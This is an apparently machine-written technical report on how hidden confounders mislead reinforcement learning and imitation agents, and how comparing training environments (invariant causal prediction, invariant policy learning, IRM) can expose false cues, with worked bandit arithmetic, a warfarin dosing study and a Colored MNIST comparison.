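# Training reinforcement learning agents across environments with different confounders

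## How a hidden common cause misleads a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent can come to rely on a cue that predicts reward only because a hidden factor affects both. When that factor changes after training, the agent fails. Training the agent in several environments, where the hidden factor takes different values, can reveal that the cue is unreliable.

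### Basic terms

At each time step t the agent receives a *state* sₜ, a list of measurements such as its own speed and the distance to the car ahead. It picks an *action* aₜ, such as braking. The simulator or the physical world then returns a number, the *reward* rₜ, and moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and usually some chance. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its *policy*, written π(a | s): the probability of action a in state s. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, and the *expected return* is the average of that sum over everything that chance can bring. For an episode of T steps starting in state s, it is

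V(s) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | s₁ = s, actions drawn from π ].

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, an objective that doesn't refer to causes. A policy scores well if its actions suit the states that come up during training, whatever the reason.

A *structural causal model* gives each variable in a set one assignment, which computes the variable from its direct causes and random noise. Two variables that share a cause will correlate even if neither affects the other. The shared cause is then a *confounder*, and the correlation is a *spurious correlation*. An *intervention* replaces one variable's assignment and leaves the others unchanged. Researchers write it with the operator do(·) to distinguish setting a value from observing it.

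*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The door gives a reward only if the agent has the key. A well-trained agent always fetches the key first, so anyone who sees it next to the door can safely conclude that it has the key. That conclusion no longer follows if the experimenter places the agent next to the door at the start of the episode. Suau argues that an agent can learn to treat its location as evidence that it has the key, and will then walk up to the door without it.

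### Daylight and traffic

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a driving example in which the confounder is outside the agent. Roads are busy by day and quiet at night, but neither brightness nor traffic causes the other. The sun and human activity, which the agent does not observe, account for both.

The state of an agent trained on such roads includes the brightness of the scene and the vehicles around it. Because brightness and traffic always rise and fall together during training, a policy that slows down for traffic earns much the same reward as one that slows down in daylight, or any mixture of the two. Training therefore does not favor the policy that responds to traffic. If a special event then fills the streets one evening, human activity no longer follows daylight, and the roads are dark but busy. To the extent that the policy depends on brightness, the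 agent drives through heavy traffic as if the road were clear.

Ding and colleagues built this case in the Carla driving simulator. During training, daytime roads carried many vehicles and evening roads carried none. They trained a policy with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that learns from the agent's own driving, and scaled its reward under those conditions to 1.00. When they reversed the link, so that evenings were busy and days were empty, the reward fell to 0.56. They also designed seven similar tasks. Across all eight, policies trained the ordinary way kept between 0.08 and 0.81 of their reward. The lowest figure came from opening a door whose handle height had correlated with its distance, and the highest from a crossing where pedestrians had always obeyed the lights.

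These figures probably mix two effects. The agent never encountered a busy evening in training, so part of the loss may come from unfamiliarity rather than from trust in the false cue. The drop is in the direction that the causal account predicts, but its size is not a clean measure of confounding. This report covers the robust training method that Ding and colleagues propose as a remedy later, among the substitutes for varied environments.

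### Where the confounding sits

In the daylight example, the confounder links two parts of the state. Ding and colleagues model this as a decision process in which each component of the next state depends on the current state, the action and a hidden variable cₜ, while the reward depends only on the state and the action. They distinguish tasks in which one of the linked parts is irrelevant from tasks in which both matter. If a robot has to lift a cube, for example, the cube's colour is irrelevant, and the agent would lose nothing by ignoring it. But a robot that opens a door needs to know both the height of the handle and how far away the door is, so the agent has to use both features without assuming that they are correlated.

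Confounding can also link an observed feature to the reward itself. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, study this in contextual bandits, which are decision problems of a single step: the agent receives some features, picks an action, collects a reward and starts afresh. In their example a hidden variable U affects the reward and also shows up in a feature X₁, through the assignment

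X₁ = γU + noise.

If we ignore a second, harmless feature, the reward is U for action 0 and −U for action 1. The environment determines γ, which is 1 in training and −1 in the test. In training, a positive X₁ suggests a positive U, so the agent learns to take action 0 whenever X₁ is positive. In the test, the same rule picks the wrong action more often than the right one. If U and the noise both follow a standard normal distribution, the rule's average reward per round is 1/√π (about 0.56) in training and −1/√π in the test. A policy that ignores X₁ gets an average reward of zero from U in both environments.

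The remaining possibility is a link between the action and the reward, which arises when the agent learns from records of someone else's actions. Suppose doctors gave a stronger drug to patients who looked worse, but the hospital's files do not mention how anyone looked. In the files, patients who got the stronger drug have worse outcomes, so a policy trained on them may learn to avoid a drug that helps.

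### Why acting for oneself is only a partial escape

An agent that chooses its own actions avoids the hospital's problem because its policy selects each action from the observed state alone, without using the hidden variable. Each choice is a causal intervention that removes the arrow from the patient's looks to the drug, so the patient's outcome reflects the drug's effect.

The intervention leaves every other assignment in place, however. Whether the driving agent brakes or accelerates, the sun and human activity still set brightness and traffic. Similarly, a bandit agent that tried both actions a million times at every value of X₁ would still conclude that action 0 yields more reward when X₁ is positive, which is correct in that environment. Choosing actions freely would help with these cues only if some action could set them, for instance if the driving agent could light up the street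 at night and count the cars.

An agent's own actions can also create misleading cues. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a T-shaped maze where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives the reward. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Its location then reveals the signal, so it can forget the signal and still choose the right goal. When the experimenters put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that pushed agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer pick the right goal. The policy is the confounder here because it determines both the agent's location and how that location relates to the reward. Suau and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which the designers introduce the correlation deliberately.

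### Levels and environments

Whether training can reveal a false cue depends on the distinction between levels and environments, which is easy to lose in practice. A *level* is one instance of a task, such as one maze. An *environment* is a setting in which the confounder has one particular distribution or effect, and it can contain thousands of levels.

An agent that trains on ten thousand mazes with different walls will probably learn to navigate well. But if the cheese is in the upper right corner of every maze, a policy that heads for the cheese and a policy that heads for the corner visit the same squares and collect the same reward. Once the cheese moves, an agent with the second policy walks competently to an empty corner, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization. The number of different environments always depends on the cue being considered, and with respect to the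 corner, these ten thousand mazes are one environment. Varying the floor colour from maze to maze would not change that if the cheese stayed in the same place.

More data from one environment does not fix this problem. A larger sample reduces the random error in the estimate of each policy's expected return, but random error is not the cause. In the mazes, the two policies have exactly equal expected returns, so training on more levels would not reveal which is better. The problem is worse in the bandit, where the policy that uses X₁ earns more in the training environment than the policy that ignores it, so a larger sample makes the learner more certain of the wrong choice. Testing on fresh levels from the same environment does not help either, because the cue holds in them too. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that even data from several environments cannot separate the stable features from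 the rest if those environments are identical.

### An early demonstration

The best-known early evidence that this happens in sequential tasks comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings and receives no reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) opens with the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, a lit light is an excellent predictor of braking at the next moment, so a network that receives the dashboard along with the view of the road can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule fails when the network drives the car, because the light stays off until the car brakes. If the dashboard is masked, the network has to use the view of the road, such as a pedestrian ahead, to decide when to brake.

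In their analysis, the confounder is the previous state and action, which influence both the network's current input and the expert's current action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead treats the road hazard as the confounder, the hidden cause of both the braking and the lamp.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They gave one set of networks the ordinary state and another set the same state plus the expert's previous action. Both sets reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. The networks given only the ordinary state approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those also given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations or never got there. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted held-out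 expert moves better than the network without it, but played worse.

A measurement on MountainCar indicates why a learner can easily come to rely on the false cue. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. The expert's action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits with its two true causes, and 0.654 bits with the false cue. A learner that ranked the inputs by their association with the expert's action would rank the false cue above one of the true causes.

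De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic driving game with no planted cue. Only one of the two networks received the car's recent path.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
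| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. The spreads for interventions and collisions overlap, so the distance is better evidence of worse driving. The result is consistent with causal confusion but does not prove it, because Wang and colleagues did not aim to isolate that explanation.

To remedy this, the 2019 paper used intervention. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could run on any subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets, and kept the one that earned the most reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this found the true causes within tens of episodes. They also report that GAIL, an imitation method that practises in the simulator throughout training, did about equally well with and without the false cue, though it needed some 1,500 episodes on Hopper and never got above chance on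 the Atari games. The demonstration is therefore a limited guide to reinforcement learning, because when the false cue is a trace of the expert's past actions, a learner that acts for itself will soon discover that the cue is false. The driving agent of Ding and colleagues acted for itself throughout and still failed, because none of its actions could produce a busy evening.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objected that de Haan and colleagues had shown their results in simplified settings with a cue added by hand, and treated the previous action as the usual source of the problem in more realistic ones. Later work found the same kind of failure in physical robots. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, either sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared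 more often with one background colour. The arm succeeded in only 44% of attempts, often because it pulled sideways against a white background and brought the upper book down. After the researchers filtered the demonstrations, it succeeded in 84%. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) places a simulated four-legged robot in a maze where a hidden wind disturbs its compass. Policies that rely on the compass steer the robot into walls when the wind changes direction.

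## How differences between environments expose a false cue

How much a second environment helps expose a false cue depends on how differently the confounder affects the cue there, and on whether the learner compares the two environments or merges their data. The one-step bandit from the previous section is small enough to work out both cases exactly.

### A worked example

The earlier description left out a second feature, X₂, which affects the reward directly and has no connection with the hidden variable U. The cue is still X₁ = γU + noise. With the simplest choice of coefficients, the reward in the example of Saengkyongam and colleagues becomes

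R = X₂ + U + noise, for action 0

R = −(X₂ + U) + noise, for action 1.

U, X₂ and all the noise terms are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Action 0 is better when X₂ + U is positive, and action 1 is better when it is negative. X₁ is useful only as evidence about U, and the environment's γ determines how to interpret that evidence.

Suppose that all the training data come from an environment with γ = 1 and that the recorded actions were random. A standard learner estimates the expected reward of each action from the features, then takes the action with the higher estimate. For action 0, the expected reward is X₂ plus the expected value of U given X₁. For normal variables with mean zero, that expected value is

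E[U | X₁] = X₁ · Cov(U, X₁) / Var(X₁) = X₁ · γ / (γ² + 1).

At γ = 1 this is X₁/2, so the learner takes action 0 whenever X₂ + 0.5X₁ is positive.

To find out what such a policy earns in other environments, let w be its weight on X₁ and let Z = X₂ + wX₁ be the score whose sign decides the action. Each round pays X₂ + U if Z is positive and −(X₂ + U) if Z is negative, apart from noise that averages out. For two normal variables with mean zero, the average of such a payment is √(2/π) times their covariance, divided by the standard deviation of Z. The covariance is 1 + wγ and the variance of Z is 1 + w²(γ² + 1), which gives

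V(w, γ) = √(2/π) · (1 + wγ) / √(1 + w²(γ² + 1)).

A policy with w = 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.98 per round at γ = 1. The same policy earns 0.33 at γ = −1 and −0.21 at γ = −3, which is worse than the zero earned by tossing a coin. A policy that uses only X₂ (w = 0) earns √(2/π), or about 0.80, at every γ.

Ignoring X₁ therefore reduces reward by 0.18 per round for as long as the training conditions last. The formula also shows that a policy with a positive weight w on the cue earns more than the policy without it exactly when γ is greater than w/2. The policy trained at γ = 1 is therefore better wherever γ exceeds 0.25 and worse wherever γ is lower.

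### Pooling two environments

Pooling trains one policy on the merged data and ignores the environment labels. If every environment supplies the same number of records, a linear fit to the merged data gives X₁ the weight

w = m / (1 + m² + s²),

where m is the mean of γ over the environments and s² is its variance. The numerator is the average covariance between X₁ and U, and the denominator is the variance of X₁ in the merged data.

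When the two environments have γ = 1 and γ = −1, m and the weight are both zero, because X₁ is as misleading in one environment as it is helpful in the other. When they have γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, m is 0.75 and s² is 0.0625, so the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. The table shows the resulting policies' reward per round in five environments.

| Training data | Weight on X₁ | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 | γ = −1 | γ = −3 |
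|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 only | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.33 | −0.21 |
| γ = 1 and γ = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.36 | −0.17 |
| γ = 1 and γ = −1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A second environment with γ = 0.5 barely changes the policy. Adding more environments helps only if it makes the confounder's effect vary more widely. For example, ten environments with γ evenly spaced between 0.5 and 1 give X₁ a weight of 0.47, slightly more than the two end points do alone, because the values in between reduce the variance of γ.

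The pooled policy in the second row uses the cue because doing so earns more than 0.80 in both training environments. Pooling maximizes the average reward over the training data, and a cue that helps in every training environment raises that average.

The exact cancellation in the third row is partly luck, because it depends on the values of γ and on how much data comes from each. If nine-tenths of the records came from γ = 1 and one-tenth from γ = −1, the weight would be 0.40, and the policy would earn 0.42 at γ = −1. With equal amounts of data from γ = 1 and γ = −3, the weight would be −0.17. The policy would then respond to X₁ in the wrong direction at γ = 1 and earn 0.65 there, less than it would earn without the cue.

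### Comparing environments instead of merging them

With environment labels, a learner can fit each environment separately. It then gives X₁ a weight of 0.5 where γ = 1 and 0.4 where γ = 0.5, while the weight on X₂ is 1 in both. The change in X₁'s weight shows that the relation between X₁ and the reward depends on the environment, even though X₁ is helpful in both.

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this comparison into a general method, *invariant causal prediction*. The method concerns prediction rather than action, and starts from a target variable, a list of candidate predictors, and data from several environments. Its central assumption is that the same mechanism computes the target from its direct causes in every environment, with the same distribution of noise. Everything else may change, including the predictors and how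 they affect one another. The target's distribution given all its direct causes must then be the same in every environment. Its distribution given some other set of predictors may vary if that set leaves out a direct cause or includes a variable that the target affects.

For every subset of the predictors, the procedure tests whether the target depends on those predictors in the same way in all environments. It discards the subsets that fail and returns the variables that all the remaining subsets have in common.

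If each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting an invariant subset, then with at least 95% probability, every variable the method reports is a cause. This is because the true set of causes is one of the subsets tested, and it passes its test with at least 95% probability. When it passes, any variable common to all the subsets that pass must belong to it.

The guarantee still holds if the method misses some or all of the causes. With a single environment, for example, the empty subset passes the test, so the passing subsets share no variables and the method identifies no causes.

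Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary observations, which rules out the empty subset. No significant difference remained once the analysis accounted for a second gene, YPL273W, so the subset containing only that gene passes. The knockouts targeted neither gene.

The paper offers two versions of the test for linear models. The first fits a regression to all environments but one and checks how well it predicts the one left out. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether the *residuals*, the differences between actual and predicted values, have the same mean and variance in each environment.

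On the bandit's action-0 records from γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the faster version produces residuals that average zero in both environments but have a variance of 1.50 in the first and 1.80 in the second. With enough data, the variance test will therefore reject the subset {X₁, X₂}, which pooling would have kept. With γ = 1 and γ = −1, the faster version detects no difference, because the pooled weight on X₁ is zero and the residuals have a variance of 2 in both environments. Missing the difference does no harm here, since the pooled fit does not use the cue. The version that predicts one environment from the others would detect the difference, because the weights on X₁ fitted separately in each environment are 0.5 and −0.5.

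Such a test needs more data when the environments differ less. A direct comparison takes about 1,700 action-0 records from each environment to detect the difference between weights of 0.5 and 0.4 with 80% probability at the 5% significance level. Fewer than 20 are enough to detect the difference between 0.5 and −0.5. Merging similar environments before the test gives larger samples but removes some of the contrast, a trade-off that Peters and colleagues discuss.

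Their main results also assume that no hidden variable influences the target. The bandit violates this assumption because the hidden variable U affects the reward. The comparison still works because the environments change only how X₁ relates to U. U has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of X₂, so the relation between X₂ and the reward is stable.

### From prediction to policies

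Saengkyongam and colleagues adapted the idea to decisions and allowed for hidden variables. They represent the environment as an extra node in the causal graph, with arrows to every variable whose assignment it changes. A subset of features is invariant if, under a policy that uses only those features, conditioning on them blocks every path between the environment node and the reward. A policy is invariant if it uses only such a subset. In the bandit, {X₂} is invariant, but no subset containing X₁ is.

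Their algorithm learns from an earlier policy's log. Each record contains the features, the action, the reward, the environment label and the probability with which the earlier policy chose that action. This creates a problem that ordinary prediction does not have, because the earlier policy's choices affect the rewards in the log. Suppose that policy relied on X₁ in much the same way as the policy trained at γ = 1. It would have earned about 0.98 per round at γ = 1 and 0.33 at γ = −1, although X₂ has the same distribution in both environments. The relation between X₂ and the reward would seem to change, but only because the earlier policy used X₁. A direct comparison of the logs from the two environments would therefore reject {X₂}, which is the correct subset.

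The algorithm corrects for this by resampling. It goes through the following steps for each subset S:

1. Choose a test policy that uses only the features in S, such as one that always takes action 0.
2. In each environment, draw a smaller sample from the log that resembles what the test policy would have produced. The weight of a record is the probability of its action under the test policy divided by its probability under the earlier policy, and records with larger weights are more likely to enter the sample.
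3. Merge the samples, fit a model that predicts the reward from S, and sort the residuals by environment. If they differ by more than chance would explain, reject S.
4. If S passes, estimate the expected reward of each action from the features in S, again with weights that correct for the earlier policy. The candidate policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

Once it has tried every subset, the algorithm returns the candidate policy with the highest estimated reward. If every subset failed the test, it returns nothing.

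The second step uses only a small part of the data. *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2021) proved that the test keeps its error rate in large samples if the size of the resample grows more slowly than the square root of the size of the log. For a log of 10,000 entries, that square root is 100. The weights must also be well behaved, and they are not if the earlier policy almost never took an action that the test policy takes often.

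Resampling also assumes that the earlier policy chose its actions from the recorded features. The hospital files in the previous section violate this assumption. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies contextual bandits with both unmeasured confounding and differences between domains.

### How the search can go wrong

In theory, any test policy that uses only S leads to the same conclusion about whether S is invariant, but with limited data and a particular test, the choice of policy matters a great deal. In their experiments, Saengkyongam and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the residuals and checks whether one environment's tend to be higher than another's. In the worked example with γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a test policy that always takes action 0 produces residuals for {X₁, X₂} that are centred on zero in both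 environments and differ only in variance, so the test has essentially no power to reject the subset. If the test policy's actions depend on X₁, the average residuals of the two environments differ, but only by about 0.05.

The paper proposes searching for the test policy that makes a difference easiest to detect. The search uses half of the data and the test uses the other half, because a policy tuned and tested on the same records could produce a difference by overfitting. An alternative that needs less computation is to run one test for each action and adjust for the number of tests. Saengkyongam and colleagues also mention tests that compare whole distributions, which could detect the difference in variance.

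Failing to reject a subset that contains a false cue does more harm here than in invariant causal prediction, where an extra surviving subset can only shorten the list of reported causes. The policy algorithm selects the surviving subset with the highest estimated reward, and a false cue raises that estimate. On the data from γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a policy that uses both features earns an average of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the policy that uses X₂ alone. If there is too little data to reject {X₁, X₂}, the algorithm returns the same policy as pooling would.

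Selecting by reward has an advantage over reporting only the features shared by all subsets that pass the test. In the worked example, X₂ has the same distribution in every environment, so the empty subset also passes and invariant causal prediction would report no causes. The policy algorithm instead compares rewards, and it selects {X₂} because a policy that uses no features gets zero reward.

The number of subsets grows from 1,024 for ten features to more than a billion for thirty, which limits the search in practice. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest first removing features that do not help to predict the reward, or searching greedily by adding or removing one feature at a time. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even for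 linear models and two environments. No algorithm can therefore be fast in all cases unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The search also needs a list of separate features, which a camera image does not provide, so neural-network methods take a different approach.

### What the theorems guarantee

Saengkyongam and colleagues judge a policy by its worst case, the lowest expected reward it gets in any environment, including those missing from the training data. They first show that if the observed features account for every influence of the environment on the reward, a policy trained on data pooled across environments has the highest possible worst-case reward. Data from a single environment would work equally well, except that the sample would be smaller.

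Comparing environments is worthwhile only if something relevant is hidden from the agent. In the bandit, if the agent could see U, X₁ would add no information about the reward, and a fit to data from γ = 1 alone would give X₁ a weight of zero. The resulting policy would earn 1.13 in every environment.

This result also assumes that all combinations of feature values can occur in every environment. The driving data of Ding and colleagues violate that assumption because they contained no busy evenings, so observing the confounder would not have been enough for the agent to learn how to drive on a busy evening.

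If relevant variables are hidden, the theory relies on invariant policies, and the strength of the guarantee depends on the assumptions. In every environment, the best invariant policy on the training data does at least as well as the best fixed action, such as giving every patient the same dose. This guarantees only that using features will not make the policy worse than ignoring them all. In the bandit, either fixed action earns zero and the invariant policy earns 0.80.

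A stronger theorem states that no policy of any kind has a better worst case. It requires what Saengkyongam and colleagues call *confounding removing environments*, in which the hidden variables have no effect on the unreliable features. The bandit with γ = 0 is such an environment. X₁ is pure noise there, so no policy can earn more than 0.80, and no policy's worst case can exceed 0.80 in any collection that includes this environment.

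The conclusion fails if the agent will only meet values of γ between 0.5 and 1. Over that range, the pooled policy with a weight of 0.46 never earns less than 0.87, so it has a better worst case than the invariant policy. The argument for invariance therefore depends on the judgment that the confounder's effect could disappear or reverse in deployment. The general form of the theorem requires that, for every environment, there is one with the same distribution of observed features in which the confounding is removed.

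The theorem also assumes that each hidden variable affects the reward directly. Saengkyongam and colleagues give a counterexample with four features in which this assumption fails. In their example, {X₁, X₄} and {X₂, X₃} are both invariant, but no larger subset is. The subset that yields more reward in training may yield less in a new environment, and the training data cannot determine which to use.

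All of this assumes that at least one invariant subset exists, and that a subset which looks invariant in the training environments stays invariant elsewhere. The second assumption holds only if the training environments differ enough, which a section below discusses.

A policy may not need the entire reward distribution to be invariant. If patients at a new hospital recover better by the same amount at every dose, the distribution of outcomes changes but the best dose stays the same. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a weaker condition, effect-invariance, and proves that under suitable assumptions it is enough for a policy to work in a new environment without data from that environment. The paper also develops tests for the condition that do not require a causal graph, and an extension for when a small sample from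 the new environment is available.

### Simulations

Saengkyongam and colleagues first tested their theory on a three-action version of the bandit. They drew the reward coefficients at random and kept them fixed. Each environment had its own γ and mean for X₂, both drawn from a normal distribution with variance 4, so the cue's effect often changed sign between environments.

In one experiment, researchers used the knowledge that {X₂} is invariant to train one policy on X₂ alone, and trained another on both features, using 10,000 records from either two or six environments. They then measured each policy's *regret* in new environments, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for that environment. The invariant policy's regret stayed bounded however far the new environment was from the training environments, while the regret of the policy with both features was unbounded,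 whether it trained on two environments or six.

In the worked example, even an agent that sees U cannot earn more than 1.13 per round, which is why the policy that uses X₂ alone never falls more than 0.33 short of the best policy. A policy that relies on X₁ can fall short by almost six times as much, because its reward approaches −0.80 as γ becomes strongly negative, while the best policy for that environment earns nearly 1.13.

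In another experiment, the algorithm had to find the invariant subset in data from an earlier policy that used both features. The total number of records ranged from 1,000 to 81,000, with 500 repetitions of each condition. The test accepted {X₂} at a high rate throughout, but it accepted {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} and the empty subset less and less often as the number of records grew.

For the same total number of records, the test rejected the wrong subsets more reliably when the records came from more environments, which is consistent with the arithmetic on pooling. Each new environment's γ was chosen at random from a wide range, so adding environments tended to add contrast. It would have added much less if the values of γ had been close together.

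### The warfarin study

Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the right dose varies considerably between patients. Saengkyongam and colleagues used records of 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents. The records include each patient's optimal dose, so the experimenters could score any recommendation. They divided the doses into low, medium and high, and based the reward on the distance between the patient's optimal dose and the median dose in the recommended group. A smaller distance is meant to earn a higher reward, but the printed formula is missing a minus sign.

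The data set does not record which continent each patient came from, so the experimenters instead sorted the research groups into four clusters by the racial composition of their patients and treated each cluster as an environment. They kept the ten features that best predicted the optimal dose: four demographic, four clinical and two genetic. To create a log, they simulated an earlier policy that chose doses based on body mass index alone, and they recorded only the reward of the dose it chose.

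The study compared three methods. The invariant method took the 20 feature subsets with the strongest evidence of invariance, then kept the three with the highest estimated reward. The predictive method ignored the environments and kept the three subsets with the highest estimated reward. The last method used all ten features. The study trained each method on three clusters and tested it on the fourth, using each cluster as the test once.

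On the original data, the three methods performed about equally well in all four clusters, so invariance made no measurable difference. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the clusters may not differ much in ways that matter for dosing. The pooling result suggests a related explanation. Genetic, clinical and demographic features were all available, so little relevant information may have been hidden.

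The experimenters also used the invariance tests to look for causes of the reward. At the 5% level, the accepted subsets had no variable in common, which can happen if features are strongly correlated. A weaker analysis indicated that at least one of two variables, race and a gene called VKORC1, is a cause. The evidence about race is hard to interpret because they had used racial composition to define the environments.

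The invariant method showed an advantage only after the experimenters introduced a confounder. They removed the two genetic features from the data, making them hidden variables, and added an artificial feature. To create it, they computed a score from the two genetic features and multiplied it by a different factor in each cluster. The artificial feature has the same role as X₁ in the bandit. The simulated earlier policy used both the artificial feature and body mass index. For comparison, the experimenters included an oracle method that never uses the artificial feature.

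In this version, the invariant method earned more than both the predictive method and the method with all features in most of the test clusters, and nearly as much as the oracle. The exception was the third cluster. When trained on the other three, the invariant method failed to exclude the artificial feature, possibly because the feature's effect did not vary enough among those clusters for the test to detect. Based on the arithmetic, this failure is expected when training environments are too similar.

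The experimenters also checked whether stronger evidence of invariance goes with better performance in a new cluster. They sorted the subsets into four groups by training reward so that they could compare subsets that had performed similarly in training. Within these groups, policies whose subsets had higher p-values in the invariance test tended to get higher rewards in the test cluster. The correlation was strongest in the fourth cluster, where the invariant method also had its largest lead. The invariance test therefore gave information about performance in new clusters that training reward did not, at least for a confounder that the experimenters had designed.

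## Learning an invariant policy with neural networks

Testing subsets of the inputs does not work on images, so neural-network methods compare environments using features that the network computes from the image.

### Why subsets of pixels do not work

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a network can do well in training by classifying the background. It then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand in pastures, and 90% in photographs from another. This difference shows that the background is unreliable. But no fixed set of pixels contains the cow and leaves out the grass, because the cow's position varies between photographs.

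In one experiment, the images are handwritten digits coloured red or green. A red digit appears only in the image's red channel and a green one only in the green channel, so any set of pixel values that shows the digit's shape also reveals its colour, even if the digits are centred. Adding the two channels produces a grey digit with no colour information, but this sum is a new feature that a search over subsets of the original pixel values would never find.

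The causal assumptions behind subset testing don't suit pixels either, because the causal relations hold between the objects in front of the camera, not between pixels. The learner has to recover something like those objects before it can determine which of them matter.

### One predictor for all environments

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) splits the model into a *representation* Φ, which turns the input into features, and a predictor w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let Rᵉ be the average prediction error in environment e. The objective has two levels:

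minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other predictor on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

The constraint means that refitting the predictor on any single environment would not improve it there. If Φ keeps the background of the photographs, the best predictor relies on it more heavily in the country where 90% of cows stand in pastures than in the one where 80% do, so no single w is best in both countries. A single w can be best in both if Φ keeps only the animal's shape.

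For squared error, the constraint requires the average target given the features to be the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction is stricter because it compares the whole distribution of the residuals. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately relaxed this requirement. If the target is noisier in one environment than in another, a residual test rejects even the true causes, although the best prediction rule is the same in both.

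Solving the two-level problem exactly would mean refitting a predictor in every environment for each candidate Φ. The practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ] over Φ.

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number fixed at 1. The gradient measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if we scaled all predictions slightly. It is zero if no rescaling would help in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the prediction error.

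Arjovsky and colleagues show that a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best predictor in each environment, works badly. As Φ shrinks a false cue towards zero, the best predictor compensates with an ever larger weight. The distance therefore grows as the representation approaches the correct one, then drops abruptly when it reaches it. The gradient penalty changes smoothly, but the problem can still have several local solutions, and the result depends on where training starts.

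### The penalty in the bandit

In the one-step bandit, the reward for action 0 is X₂ + U + noise and the cue is X₁ = γU + noise. If the learner predicts this reward as aX₂ + bX₁ and measures squared error, the gradient in the penalty is

2 · [a² + b²(γ² + 1) − a − bγ].

The gradient is zero in both training environments, γ = 1 and γ = −1, only if b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 gives the lower error, so the predictor IRM learns is X₂, which does not depend on the cue.

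With γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, IRM selects the wrong predictor because ⅔(X₁ + X₂) also has a penalty of zero and has a lower average squared error than X₂ alone (1.83 versus 2.00). A policy based on this predictor takes action 0 when X₁ + X₂ is positive. It earns 0.92 per round at γ = 1, 0.80 at γ = 0.5 and nothing at γ = −1, less than the pooled policy in each case.

The false predictor satisfies the original constraint as well as the penalty, since the average reward for a given value of X₁ + X₂ is two-thirds of that value in both environments. This match is a coincidence of the two values of γ, and it would fail in a third environment with any other value. Comparing the residual variances, 1.67 and 2.00, would also reveal the problem, but IRM does not do this. Subset testing would never have tried the sum X₁ + X₂. Searching over representations makes it possible to handle images, but it also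 creates more ways for a false cue to look invariant. The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues prove for linear problems would require more than two environments here.

The example also shows how much the choice of predictor depends on λ. The pooled predictor's weight of 0.46 on X₁ is close to the best weights in the two environments, 0.5 and 0.4, so its penalty is only 0.005 in each. Unless λ exceeds about 35, the pooled predictor has a better total than any predictor with zero penalty. Choosing λ by training error would favour a small value.

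### Coloured digits

The Colored MNIST experiment uses coloured images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, divided into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that recognizes every digit is right 75% of the time. They then coloured the images so that colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

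| Training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooling on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

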